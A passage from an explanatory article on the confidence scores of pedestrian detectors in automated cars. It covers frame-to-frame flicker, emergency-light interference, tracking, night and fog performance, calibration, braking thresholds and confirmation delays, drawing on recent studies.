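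They attribute the remaining changes to the camera, which keeps adjusting its exposure time and its gain (the amplification of the signal) to make the video pleasant to watch. Random noise from the image sensor may also contribute. The size of the changes depended on the camera model. With two other camera models, the maximum change between two frames was 13.1% and 4.4%.

This wasn't driving video, and the percentages are the worst changes in each test, not typical ones. Compression may also not affect a detector that reads images straight from a car's camera, though it may affect tests on recorded video. But a moving car adds motion blur, vibration and constantly changing light, so its detector is unlikely to be steadier than one tested on a table of models.

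### Losing a pedestrian on the way to a collision

In *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2024) ran a RetinaNet on front-camera images from 142 driving sequences in the Argoverse collection. They selected sequences in which the car and a pedestrian could have collided, based on their positions and speeds.

In one sequence, the detector returned no box for a distant pedestrian until 2.5 seconds before the possible collision, and it lost the person again at about 2.25 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car would have been about 35 metres away at the first detection and would have travelled 3.5 metres before the box disappeared.

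The loss coincided with a sudden change in the optical flow, which is the apparent motion of each pixel from one image to the next. Something may have briefly covered the pedestrian. The researchers used this observation to check the detector. For each pedestrian, they fitted a straight line to the flow inside the box over the current frame and the previous five. Large departures from the line lowered a credibility score between 0 and 1.

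With a cutoff of 0.3, the check flagged every miss in the last second before a possible collision and 94% of misses in the second before that. It wrongly flagged at most 2% of the correct detections in either second. The researchers located the missed pedestrians using hand-labelled boxes, but a car's software would have to extrapolate their positions from earlier boxes. Extrapolating gave nearly the same results, but it needs at least two earlier detections of the same person.

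In 17 of the 142 sequences, the detector missed the pedestrian or drew a badly fitting box at a critical moment. The detector's average precision for pedestrians was only about 0.35, and the researchers didn't try to improve it because they wanted a variety of failures to study. The 17 sequences are therefore not an estimate of how often production cars fail this way.

### Emergency lights

Flashing lights can change scores far more than a one-pixel shift does. In *PaniCar* (2025), Feldman, Shams and colleagues fitted emergency lights to ordinary cars and recorded them with seven driver-assistance cameras, including the front camera of a Tesla Model 3. They ran four public detectors on the recordings: YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN.

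In the Tesla recording, the scores for the car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off. When the lights were on, the scores from YOLOv9, SSD and Faster R-CNN varied widely and at times fell below 0.4. In the most extreme pair of frames, SSD's score for the same car was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

The timing is good evidence that the lamps caused the swings. In a recording from another camera, all four detectors' scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second. A light sensor pointed at the lamps measured the same frequency, which disappeared from both the scores and the sensor readings when the lamps were off.

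The effect depended on the lamps. With a blue set, Faster R-CNN still scored the car above 0.9 in about 90% of frames. With a red and blue set, about 20% of its scores were below 0.4. Darkness made the swings wider. In a separate test with a phone camera five metres from the car, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in the dark. Many thresholds would still accept a score of 0.59.

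Feldman and colleagues began the study because of 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They used a Tesla's camera but had no access to its detector, so they can't establish what caused those crashes. They measured scores for cars, not people, though glare that changes the colours of a whole car could plausibly also affect the score for a police officer standing beside it. When they reported their results, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that hadn't responded properly to flashing emergency lights.

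The researchers also built a partial fix that removes the glare from each image and adds a second detector trained on pictures with emergency lights. On videos of real emergency vehicles, it raised the lower end of the score range by 0.33 for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN.

### What tracking can recover

A person who was on the pavement a thirtieth of a second ago is almost certainly still nearby. Some detectors use this fact by combining features from several frames inside the network, but Taherin and colleagues note that such detectors typically need special components or retraining. A more common approach leaves the detector unchanged and adds a tracker, which keeps a record, or track, of each object and matches new boxes to it.

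Many trackers discard low-scoring boxes before matching. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *ByteTrack*, show what this loses with the example of a person whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1 as something blocks the view. A threshold of 0.5 ends the track, although the detector is still drawing a box in the right place. ByteTrack keeps such boxes a little longer. For each frame, it

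1. predicts where each tracked object should be, based on its earlier movement,
2. matches the boxes that score above 0.6 to the tracks,
3. tries to match the lower-scoring boxes to the tracks that are left, using only their overlap with the predicted position,
4. deletes the low-scoring boxes that still have no match, and starts new tracks from the unmatched high-scoring ones.

This raised tracking accuracy on MOT17, a collection of pedestrian videos, to 76.6, from 74.6 for a similar tracker that ignored low-scoring boxes. The measure subtracts misses, false detections and mistaken identities from 100. The tracker also confused one person with another less often, 159 times instead of 291. Driving video was harder because the moving camera and low frame rate made the predicted positions unreliable, so Zhang and colleagues matched high-scoring boxes by appearance there instead.

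Feldman and colleagues also applied ByteTrack and two other trackers to their emergency-light recordings, and found that none of the three made up for the detector's losses. However, their plots show confidence scores, and a tracker can keep following a car while its score falls, so the result is clearer about the scores than about whether the trackers kept following the cars.

Another approach raises the low scores. *COVTrack++* (Qian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares boxes that score between 0.05 and 0.5 with confident boxes of the same class in the previous frame, by appearance and position. If the match is good, the software combines their scores. With equal weights, a box at 0.35 whose matches average 0.9 rises to 0.63, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.5. It can then help raise the score of a weak box in the next frame.

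This method was designed for general video with hundreds of classes, where flicker is especially common, and its settings may not suit a quiet street. Taken literally, the settings require more than one confident object of the same class for even the weakest boost, so a pedestrian walking alone would get none. The boost also changes what a score means. Even if 63% of the boxes the detector itself scores at 0.63 are correct, boxes raised to 0.63 may be correct more or less often.

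Albireo, the system that Taherin and colleagues built, can output a box even when the detector returns none. If a confirmed object has no match in the current frame, and its last real detection scored at least 0.5, Albireo places a box at the object's predicted position, for at most two detector frames in a row. The researchers tested it on 200 dashcam clips with three recent detectors: YOLO11x, YOLO26x and RF-DETR-Large.

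Such gaps appeared in 56% to 61% of the frames on which a detector ran, meaning that at least one confirmed object had no match. Most of these clips show many objects at once, and some of the missing ones had probably gone behind something, so this percentage isn't the share of objects that flicker. Filling the gaps raised average precision from 0.577 to 0.617 with YOLO26x. But Albireo also skips some frames to save energy, and it skipped fewer in the version that scored 0.617. Simply running YOLO26x on every frame gave 0.609, so the net benefit was small.

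Longer gaps are harder to fill. Accuracy fell when the researchers allowed five or eight frames, because boxes stayed on the screen after the objects had moved or left. The clips had five labelled frames a second, so two frames lasted 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres. A pedestrian who suddenly changes direction at a crossing can be somewhere else by then. The filled-in box also carries the object's last real score, so a 0.9 may describe an earlier image.

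Neighbouring frames are nearly the same image, so a detector that misses a person in one frame is more likely to miss them in the next. If a parked car hides the person's legs for a second, it hides them in all 30 frames recorded in that second. If misses were independent, gaps would usually be short. A detector that missed someone in one frame out of five would miss them three times in a row less than 1% of the time.

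Trackers can also make an object's label more stable. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a traffic-sign system that takes a majority vote over the last five classified frames of each track, then locks the label once its average score is high enough. The same idea could help when the label for a person pushing a bicycle keeps changing, as it did before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. But the system can also lock a wrong label, which it then changes only after enough evidence against it.

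All these methods are more likely to keep a detection if the detector has already given that object a high score, even when the detection is wrong. If the man in the advertisement scores 0.95 in one frame and 0.4 in the next, a tracker will help to keep that false detection.

### People without a track

The woman stepping out from behind the van has no earlier detections to support her low score. If she scores 0.45 for a full second, or 30 consecutive frames, ByteTrack deletes her box as background in every frame, because the score is below its threshold of 0.6 and no existing track matches the box. COVTrack++ has no earlier high-confidence box of her to compare with, and Albireo has no confirmed object whose position it could predict.

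Her score has to exceed the threshold at least once before any of these methods can track her. Lowering the threshold for starting tracks would let them track her sooner, but it would also start more tracks for reflections and posters. Ruling those out by waiting for several detections takes time.

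## What happens to the scores at night, in bad weather and in unfamiliar places?

Darkness and fog can affect every frame of a journey, so a tracker can't fill in the missed detections as it can when an object is missed for only a few frames. Both are examples of domain shift, a difference between the images a detector was trained on and the images it processes in use. A new city or a new camera can also cause domain shift.

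### Why a shift can affect both detection and scores

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) reviews research on detectors in unfamiliar settings and separates several causes of their poorer performance there. The images can look different from the training images, objects can appear at other sizes and in other surroundings, and some classes can become more or less common. The people who labelled the two sets of images may also have followed different rules. These causes often occur together.

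In the standard model, fog multiplies the contrast between a person and the background by e^(−3d/V), where d is the person's distance and V is the visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. At a visibility of 100 metres, 47% of the contrast is left for a pedestrian 25 metres away and 22% for one 50 metres away. Filters that respond to edges then produce smaller numbers, and the pedestrian logit usually falls. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that if no candidate box fits the person any more, the later stages of the network can't restore one.

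Scores can also be wrong in a new place where pedestrians look exactly as they did in training but are more or less common. Suppose again that 700 of 1,000 look-alike candidates in the training images are pedestrians and 300 are posts, so the detector scores each of them at 0.7. On a country road with half as many pedestrians and the same number of posts, 350 of 650 candidates would be pedestrians, or 54%, so a score of 0.7 would be too high. In a city centre with twice as many pedestrians as in the training images and the same number of posts, 1,400 of 1,700 would be pedestrians, or 82%, so the same score would be too low.

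A detector can also stay calibrated when conditions change. If fog makes a pedestrian hard to recognise and the score drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the lower score may accurately reflect the weaker evidence, but a threshold of 0.5 now discards the box.

### Trained on clear days, tested at night

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on other clear daytime images from BDD100K and on ACDC, a set of street images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The table gives the results for YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five in clear weather. Precision and recall are for people only, while the calibration error covers cars, buses, trucks and people together.

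| Condition | Images | Precision, people | Recall, people | Calibration error, all classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear day | 3,563 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.021 |
| Fog | 490 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.019 |
| Rain | 1,661 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.016 |
| Snow | 496 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.016 |
| Night | 487 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.014 |

At night the detector missed 64% of the labelled people, up from 45% on clear days. Precision barely changed, and the calibration error was lower than in any other condition. An engineer who checked only the detector's pedestrian boxes and the calibration error would not have noticed the increase in missed people. The two YOLOv8 models in the test showed the same pattern.

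For cars, by contrast, YOLO11m's precision fell from 0.85 to 0.69 at night, so darkness added false detections as well as misses. Calibration error rose for the other two detectors, from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.26 at night and 0.28 in rain for Faster R-CNN, and from 0.44 to 0.58 at night for DETR.

### How scores can stay calibrated while recall falls

Suppose a car passes 1,000 pedestrians by day and 1,000 at night, and its detector gives every pedestrian box a score of either 0.75 or 0.10.

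| | Day | Night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boxes scoring 0.75 | 720, of which 540 are correct | 480, of which 360 are correct |
| Boxes scoring 0.10 | 1,000, of which 100 are correct | 1,500, of which 150 are correct |
| Pedestrians with no correct box | 360 | 490 |

The scores match the precision exactly by day and at night, so the D-ECE is zero in both cases. With a threshold of 0.5, precision stays at 75%, but recall falls from 54% by day to 36% at night because the high-scoring group has 180 fewer people. Of those, 50 are now in the low-scoring group, which the threshold discards. The other 130 have no box, so they can't affect the D-ECE.

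The calibration error can fall without any score becoming more accurate. Suppose only 65% of the boxes scoring 0.75 are correct, both by day and at night, while the low scores are still exactly right. The D-ECE is then 0.042 by day and 0.024 at night, because a smaller share of the night boxes are overconfident. This could explain some or all of YOLO11m's apparent improvement from 0.021 to 0.014.

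### How much can the weather test support?

The average calibration error of 0.02 depends on which boxes were counted, and Mahin and colleagues don't state a minimum score. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, kept every box scoring above 0.001 when they ran a larger YOLO model on BDD100K, and got about 153 boxes per image. The clear test images in the Mahin study have about 13 labelled objects each. If that study used a similar minimum, roughly nine in ten boxes were wrong, and most of those scored near zero. The average would then be a poor measure of the error in boxes scoring above 0.5, which are the ones a car would act on.

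The figure for DETR must describe a different mix of boxes from the one for YOLO11m. DETR's precision at night was 0.35 or lower for every class, so an average gap of 0.58 has to come mostly from scores that were too high. The average score must therefore have been high, which is impossible if most of the boxes scored near zero. Either the minimum score differed between detectors, or DETR rarely produced low scores. In both cases, the 0.014 for YOLO11m and the 0.58 for DETR are not directly comparable.

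The steady precision may also be partly due to how the threshold was chosen. The validation program that Ultralytics supplies with its models reports precision and recall at the confidence threshold that gives the best F1 on the test images. If the researchers used it, the threshold could have been lower for the night images. In that case, a car that kept its daytime threshold would probably have missed more than 64% of people at night.

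The night images contain 829 people, so the fall in recall for people is too large to be chance. Some other figures rest on very few objects. The fog images contain 23 buses, and the night images contain 22 trucks, of which YOLO11m found five (a recall of 0.23). The study's headline measure gives all four classes equal weight, and by that measure YOLO11m lost 54% of its average precision at night, compared with 35% for people alone. The calibration error, however, mostly reflects cars, which make up 85% of the labelled objects in the clear test images and 69% at night.

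The camera and country changed along with the weather, since BDD100K comes from dashboard cameras in the United States and ACDC from a different camera in Switzerland. YOLO11m's mean average precision was slightly higher in fog (0.688) than in clear weather (0.682). Fog doesn't improve a camera's view, so the fog scenes must have been easier in some other way. A test on clear daytime images from ACDC would have separated the effect of weather from the effect of place. Comparing the ACDC conditions with each other partly avoids this problem, and recall of people was lowest at night in that comparison too.

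### Was DETR a fair test of its type?

The study uses DETR as its example of a transformer-based detector and finds it the least reliable. But this DETR was poor even in clear weather. Its mean average precision was 0.28, compared with 0.68 for YOLO11m, and its average precision for people was only 0.19. Munir, Khan and colleagues (2023) note in *Cal-DETR* that the original DETR is very slow to train.

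Mahin and colleagues trained all five detectors for 100 passes through the training images, at the same learning rate of 0.001. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Carion and colleagues, who designed DETR, trained it at a rate at least ten times smaller, for 300 or more passes through a training set nearly ten times as large. The DETR in the weather test was therefore probably badly trained, so its calibration error is weak evidence about transformers in general.

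Other tests, including the one by Huseljic and colleagues described earlier, suggest the opposite. Oksuz and colleagues trained four detectors on COCO and tested them on everyday photographs from another collection. Before any correction, the localisation-aware calibration error was 15.9% for Deformable DETR and 43.3% for Faster R-CNN.

Rankings by accuracy can change with the conditions too. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) compares three detectors under 4,201 combinations of fog and low light. At one combination, the transformer RT-DETR-L had the highest F1, at 0.667, and YOLO11s the lowest, at 0.643. But YOLO11s met the required accuracy in 3,007 combinations, and RT-DETR-L in only 489. A test at a single level of fog and darkness could have favoured either detector.

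### New cities and new cameras

Oksuz and colleagues also tested detectors for driving with thresholds fixed in advance, as a carmaker has to do. They trained Faster R-CNN and ATSS to detect pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles in nuImages pictures from Boston and Singapore. They then used other nuImages pictures to pick the threshold for each class that best balanced false detections, misses and loose boxes. Finally, they tested both detectors on 45,000 BDD100K images from other cities and cameras, including some taken at night and in bad weather. Faster R-CNN's average precision fell from 55.0 to 23.2.

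The researchers also made damaged copies of the test images by adding effects such as blur, noise, fog and snow. The table shows the results after they corrected the scores using nuImages. A box needed an overlap of only 0.1 to count as correct, so loosely fitting boxes don't explain the misses.

| Detector | Test images | Accepted boxes that were false | Objects missed | Localisation-aware calibration error |
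| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | new cities | 13.2% | 58.1% | 9.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | new cities, damaged | 12.2% | 74.7% | 7.2% |
| ATSS | new cities | 14.2% | 55.7% | 8.8% |
| ATSS | new cities, damaged | 14.3% | 72.5% | 6.8% |

Most of the errors were misses. The thresholds that balanced misses and false detections on nuImages were too strict for the new streets. The best thresholds for the new images were different, most clearly for bicycles.

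The damaged images also give the best support for the pattern in YOLO11m's results. Misses rose by about 17 percentage points while the calibration error fell. The researchers had discarded low-scoring boxes before measuring, so a large number of boxes scoring near zero can't explain the fall. However, the result may look better than it should because the detectors could reject the most heavily damaged images without penalty. They were "self-aware", meaning that they could reject a whole image if even its three highest-scoring boxes had low scores on average.

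Rejecting an image could warn a car that its camera has become unreliable. But every ordinary street image in the test contained at least one object of a known class, so the test doesn't show whether the detector would also reject an empty road at night, which would produce no confident boxes either.

### What a clear-day threshold costs at night

Taylor and colleagues measured how many false detections result from lowering a threshold that is too strict. They used YOLOv8x as its developers had trained it and chose a threshold at which it missed 20% of objects on clear days in BDD100K. At night, the detector missed between 28% and 36% at the same threshold, depending on the weather. Lowering the threshold brought the miss rate back to 20%, but the detector then returned between 43 and 117 false detections per image. Even at a threshold of 0.001, between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching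 box.

Their results also suggest that a given score meant roughly the same chance of a detection being real in different weather. Suppose engineers will accept ten false detections to avoid one miss. They should then keep any box with at least a 1 in 11 chance (about 9.1%) of being real. If a score means the same chance in all weather, one threshold should be best everywhere, even though more objects go undetected at night. Taylor and colleagues found that separate thresholds for each kind of weather made little difference, giving a total penalty for misses and false detections between 0.98 and 1.03 times that of a single threshold.

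Foggy images from another dataset were an exception. The researchers trained a second program on BDD100K to estimate each box's chance of being real from the detector's output. They then applied it to DAWN, a collection of traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. In the foggy images, boxes given about a 9.1% chance of being real were real 17% of the time. Because the estimates were too low, a car relying on them would have discarded boxes worth keeping.

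Errors in low light can also be mostly false alarms. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) tests a system in which the camera checks obstacles that radar has found. In the evening, the system still confirmed every real obstacle, but its precision fell from about 0.77 to 0.27 because street lights and reflective surfaces produced extra edges in the image. The test included only 92 evening cases and used a very low threshold of 0.025. The check also seems to depend heavily on edges, so its output isn't directly comparable with a detector's confidence score.

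### Does calibration get worse?

The three studies that counted missed objects on shifted street images all found more misses. This is the firmest result, because they used different detectors and different images. The evidence on calibration is mixed, even for the same detector. In the Mahin study, Faster R-CNN's calibration error rose in every kind of bad weather. In the nuImages test, its uncorrected error rose only from 23.5% to 26.5% in the new cities, and its corrected error fell when the images were damaged.

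Detectors also differ in whether their scores are too high or too low. On the same new streets, Faster R-CNN was overconfident and ATSS was underconfident. A carmaker that lowered all scores to compensate for bad weather would therefore make some detectors' scores less accurate.

The effect on scores probably depends on how the new scenes differ from the training images. *Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2021) reports that a detector trained on computer-generated streets was poorly calibrated on real ones, while one trained on the real streets was much better calibrated. Simulated streets differ from real ones in textures, layout and the mix of objects, while darkness mainly removes detail. Lost detail can lower both scores and precision, but a poster or post that never appeared in the simulation may lead to a wrong detection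 with a high score.

None of the calibration figures above is for pedestrians alone, so pedestrian scores could contain large errors that those figures don't show. Deshmukh and colleagues list dozens of methods for adapting detectors to new conditions, but almost none of them explicitly addresses recall or calibration.

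## What does the car do with the score, and what follows if it is taken as a probability?

In a conventional design, several more programs process a pedestrian's box before the car brakes. The first discards boxes that score below the operating threshold. A tracker matches the rest to earlier boxes and reports an object once enough boxes match. If the car has radar or lidar, another program compares the objects those sensors detect with the camera's. A predictor then estimates where each object will move over the next few seconds, and a planner brakes or steers if an object's predicted path meets the car's. The score has its largest effect at the first step, because in most designs the later programs never receive boxes below the threshold.

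### Choosing a threshold from costs

If the score were the probability p that someone is in the car's path, engineers could calculate the threshold. Braking for nothing has a cost, C_false, which the car pays with probability 1 − p. Failing to brake for a real person costs C_miss, with probability p. Braking is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_false is less than p × C_miss, which is the same as

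p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/100, or 0.01. The woman behind the van, with a score of 0.20, would be far above it.

The formula can also be used to work out how bad a given threshold assumes each error to be. A threshold of 0.5 implies that the two errors are equally bad, and one of 0.75 implies that a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss. Nobody thinks a false alarm is three times as bad as hitting a pedestrian, so a threshold of 0.75 makes sense only if the score isn't a probability or the car will get another chance to detect the person.

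If the scores are miscalibrated, the rule can make the car brake when it shouldn't or ignore boxes it should brake for. Suppose a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 99. If 1,000 boxes score 0.02 but only two contain a real person, the car brakes for all of them, causing 998 units of harm, when ignoring them would cause 198. If another 1,000 boxes score 0.005 but 30 contain a real person, the car ignores them all, causing 2,970 units, when braking would cause 970.

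An error in the score matters here only if it puts the box on the wrong side of the threshold. If boxes that score 0.95 are right 80% of the time, the detector is overconfident, but the car should brake at either probability. With a threshold of 0.01, the very low scores need to be accurate, but most published calibration errors leave out boxes that score below 0.30.

### Why thresholds are higher in practice

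According to Vassilev and colleagues, research on automated driving commonly uses thresholds between 0.70 and 0.80. One reason to avoid very low thresholds is that even rare doubtful boxes would trigger frequent false alarms. A camera that records ten frames a second takes 36,000 images an hour. If one image in 1,000 contained a doubtful box in the car's path, with a perfectly calibrated score of 0.02, a threshold of 0.01 would make the car brake 36 times an hour, about 35 of them unnecessarily.

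Real detectors report many objects that don't exist. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, ran three detection and tracking systems at a threshold of 0.1, two using lidar alone and one combining lidar with cameras. On about 50 minutes of driving, the three together produced about 118,000 false tracks of cars and trucks. Most were far from the car's path. The researchers then projected each object's current motion forward and kept only those that would hit the car. Of these, 99 would have slowed the car by at least 9 km/h, which is about one every 90 seconds for each system.

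Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, found a similar trade-off on recordings from the same collection. As they pushed one lidar detector towards finding every car, its precision quickly fell towards zero.

The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. It compares braking now with never braking, but the next image arrives a tenth of a second later, after the car has travelled 1.3 metres at 30 mph. Waiting for that image adds little risk when the possible pedestrian is 80 metres away but a lot when the car barely has room to stop, so the threshold for braking should fall as the distance shrinks. The car can also ease off the accelerator at a low score and brake hard only at a high one.

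Needless hard braking, which drivers call phantom braking, can cause crashes as well. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 mph and the driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react. If both brake equally hard to a standstill, the second car ends up 20 metres closer to the first, so they collide if they started less than 20 metres apart.

The best-known investigation found less danger than this suggests. In July 2026, NHTSA closed its inquiry into unexpected slowing in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA found the slowing didn't shorten the gap to the car behind enough to lead to a collision. NHTSA had 300 reports when it opened the inquiry. It later had 45 from 2024, 19 from 2025 and three from the first half of 2026. Tesla had changed its software in early 2022. But drivers don't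 report every event, and the finding covers only the braking these cars did, while a car with a threshold of 0.01 might brake harder and far more often.

The consequences of a false alarm are therefore still uncertain. In November 2026, NHTSA announced a proposal to give major carmakers until September 2031 to meet its new standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when a collision is imminent (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The agency asked for data on false activations and on the risks of unexpected braking.

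### Waiting for confirmation

Many false detections last only a frame or two, so a tracker can remove them by waiting for more. Suppose it reports a pedestrian only after three detections in a row, and each frame detects her independently with probability q. Any miss resets the count to zero. The average number of frames until the third detection in a row is

1/q + 1/q² + 1/q³.

For q = 0.7 this is 1.43 + 2.04 + 2.92, or 6.4 frames. At ten frames a second the wait is 0.64 seconds, and a car at 30 mph travels 8.6 metres in that time. The last column of the table shows a more lenient rule that accepts any three detections, even with gaps between them.

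| Chance of detection in each frame | Average wait for three in a row | Distance travelled at 30 mph | Distance if any three will do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 3.7 frames | 5.0 m | 4.5 m |
| 0.7 | 6.4 frames | 8.6 m | 5.7 m |
| 0.5 | 14 frames | 18.8 m | 8.0 m |
| 0.4 | 24.4 frames | 32.7 m | 10.1 m |

The strict rule is slowest for the people who are hardest to detect, but it is also much better at removing random errors. A false detection that appears by chance in one frame out of ten takes, on average, 1,110 frames (nearly two minutes) to occur three times in a row, but only 30 frames to occur three times in total. Neither rule removes the man in the bus-shelter advertisement, because the detector finds him in every frame.

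Kaul and colleagues use a formula that shows what a delay costs. To stop before a stationary object at distance R, a car at speed v that needs t seconds to react must brake at

v² / (2 × (R − v × t)).

Suppose the woman steps out 25 metres ahead of a car at 30 mph (13.4 m/s), and the car reacts in 0.3 seconds. If it accepts the first detection, it needs to brake at 4.3 m/s² to stop in time. If it travels another 8.6 metres before braking, it needs just over 7 m/s², which is emergency braking. Most cars can manage that on a dry road, but perhaps not on a wet one.

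Path prediction also needs time, because a small shift in a box can look like movement. If a standing man's box is 10 centimetres too far left in one frame and 10 centimetres too far right in the next, a tenth of a second later, he seems to be moving at 2 m/s, which is faster than a normal walk. Averaging over more frames makes the speed estimate steadier but delays it. Some designers have also added a delay deliberately. Uber, for example, had its test cars wait one second before emergency braking.

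### Why repeated evidence counts for less than it seems

The figure of 6.4 frames depends on each frame being an independent chance to detect the pedestrian. In one recording that Kaul and colleagues describe, the system combining lidar and cameras missed a real car almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds, or 160 frames. Even if the system had only a 10% chance of detecting that car in each frame, it would miss 160 independent frames in a row only about once in 20 million attempts. In another recording, a lidar system tracked an object that didn't exist for 19 seconds. In both cases, the cause of the error persisted from one frame to the next.

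If a detector finds 70% of pedestrians in every frame and the other 30% in none, its average success rate per frame is still 0.7, but the tracker confirms the first group after three frames and never confirms the second.

Dependence also makes it risky to combine scores as if they were probabilities. If boxes that look like the advertisement are right 80% of the time, the chance of error stays close to 20% after three detections in a row, because a figure that is a poster in the first frame is still a poster in the next two. Multiplying the three error rates as if the frames were independent would give 0.8%.

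A second sensor's errors are more independent of the first's than a second frame's would be, but both sensors can still miss the same pedestrian. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of pedestrians in clear weather and 55% in fog, and that one pedestrian in ten appears in fog. Each sensor then misses 10% overall. Both miss the same pedestrian 0.25% of the time in clear weather and 30% in fog, which averages 3.3%. Multiplying the two overall miss rates gives only 1%, which is too low by a factor of three overall and by a factor of 30 in fog. The 3.3% figure itself assumes that the sensors fail independently once the weather is known, which is false if a parked van blocks both.

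The miss rate also depends on how the software combines the sensors. If the car responds when either sensor reports a pedestrian, it misses the 3.3%. If it requires both to agree, which removes more false alarms, it misses about 17%.

Kaul and colleagues found a similar pattern. On the 50 minutes of driving, the system with lidar and cameras produced 3,440 false car tracks, compared with 36,239 and 40,172 for the two lidar systems. But it missed slightly more real cars (3,865 tracks, compared with 3,252 and 3,554). The cameras may not fully explain these differences. The researchers point out that they used the same threshold, 0.1, for all three systems, although the detectors are calibrated differently.

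### Approaching a stop sign

Vassilev and colleagues tested whether confidence rises soon enough for a car to stop at a stop sign. They averaged the scores of five detectors trained on COCO: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR, a faster variant. They counted any score below 0.20 as zero. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of the sign, and stay at or above that level.

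They calculated the stopping distance in metres as

s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f),

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. At 30 mph with a reaction time of one second, this gives 25.8 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). The simulations used a fixed 25.55 metres even in rain, so the rainy tests were lenient.

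The researchers simulated about 2,000 approaches, varying the weather, the light and the objects in front of the sign. Many went well. The researchers describe eight failures in detail as examples, so these can't be used to estimate a failure rate. In one, in clear weather, a parked ambulance partly hid the sign. The average score was near zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only when the car was less than 13.55 metres away. A car at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres in its one-second reaction time, so it would have begun to brake as it reached the sign.

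In another clear-weather simulation, this time with the sign's colour, contrast and texture altered, the average score was about 0.65 between 44 and 35 metres away, then fell to 0.15 at 32 metres. It rose to 0.70 at 23 metres, fell again to 0.42 at 17 metres and became reliably high only at about 8 metres.

The team also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it, while a human stayed in control. At 10 mph, the average rose above 0.75 at about 28 metres and stayed high until the car was 12 metres away. At 10 metres, the average dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15. It rose above 0.75 again at about 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. A car that had begun to brake might have released the brakes during the drop.

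At 25 mph, all five detectors gave the sign a score near zero until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 metres. The researchers use disagreement between detectors as a warning, but here the detectors agreed. All five networks had been trained on the same images and were processing the same half-hidden sign, so their errors were far from independent.

The averaging rule probably exaggerates some of the swings, because a score below 0.20 counts as zero. A small change around 0.20 can therefore cause a disproportionately large drop in the average. If one detector falls below 0.20, the other four must average 0.94 to keep the overall average at 0.75. If two fall below it, the overall average can't reach 0.75 even if the other three score 1.

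The study tested stop signs, which should be easier to detect than pedestrians because they have a fixed shape and colour and don't move. On the other hand, COCO contains far more people than stop signs. The 0.75 criterion and the distances therefore can't be applied to pedestrians, though the score for a half-hidden person could plausibly rise late in the same way.

### Injecting errors on purpose

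A detector test can't show how often an error would end in a collision. To study this, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, bypassed the detector and added errors directly to the list of objects that a simulated car's driving software received. The car had to find a gap and cross a street with five other vehicles on it. They ran 8,695 crossings without added errors and 9,661 with them. The table compares the odds of a collision with added errors to the odds without them, when about 1% of crossings ended in a collision. The last column shows how much closer the car came to the nearest vehicle, on average, than the usual 8.6 metres.

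| Added error | Odds of a collision | Reduction in distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.2 times | 1.4 m |
| Part of the view is blank | 4.9 times | 1.9 m |
| All positions are rotated | 2.5 times | 1.7 m |
| A phantom vehicle appears | 2.2 times | 1.6 m |
| All information arrives late | 1.8 times | 1.1 m |
| All distances are wrong by the same proportion | 1.5 times (could be chance) | 1.5 m |

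Errors that lasted for the whole run multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.9, compared with 2.3 for errors that came and went. This supports the concern about dependent frames, because a persistent error gives the car no chance to recover. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. The average wait for confirmation is close to that, at 0.64 seconds, but the simulation delayed everything the car perceived, while a confirmation rule delays only new objects.

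These ratios understate the effect of an error that occurs. The researchers set the probability of an error to between 1% and 50%, so many runs in the "added error" group contained few errors or none. At the 50% setting, the odds were 8.5 times as high.

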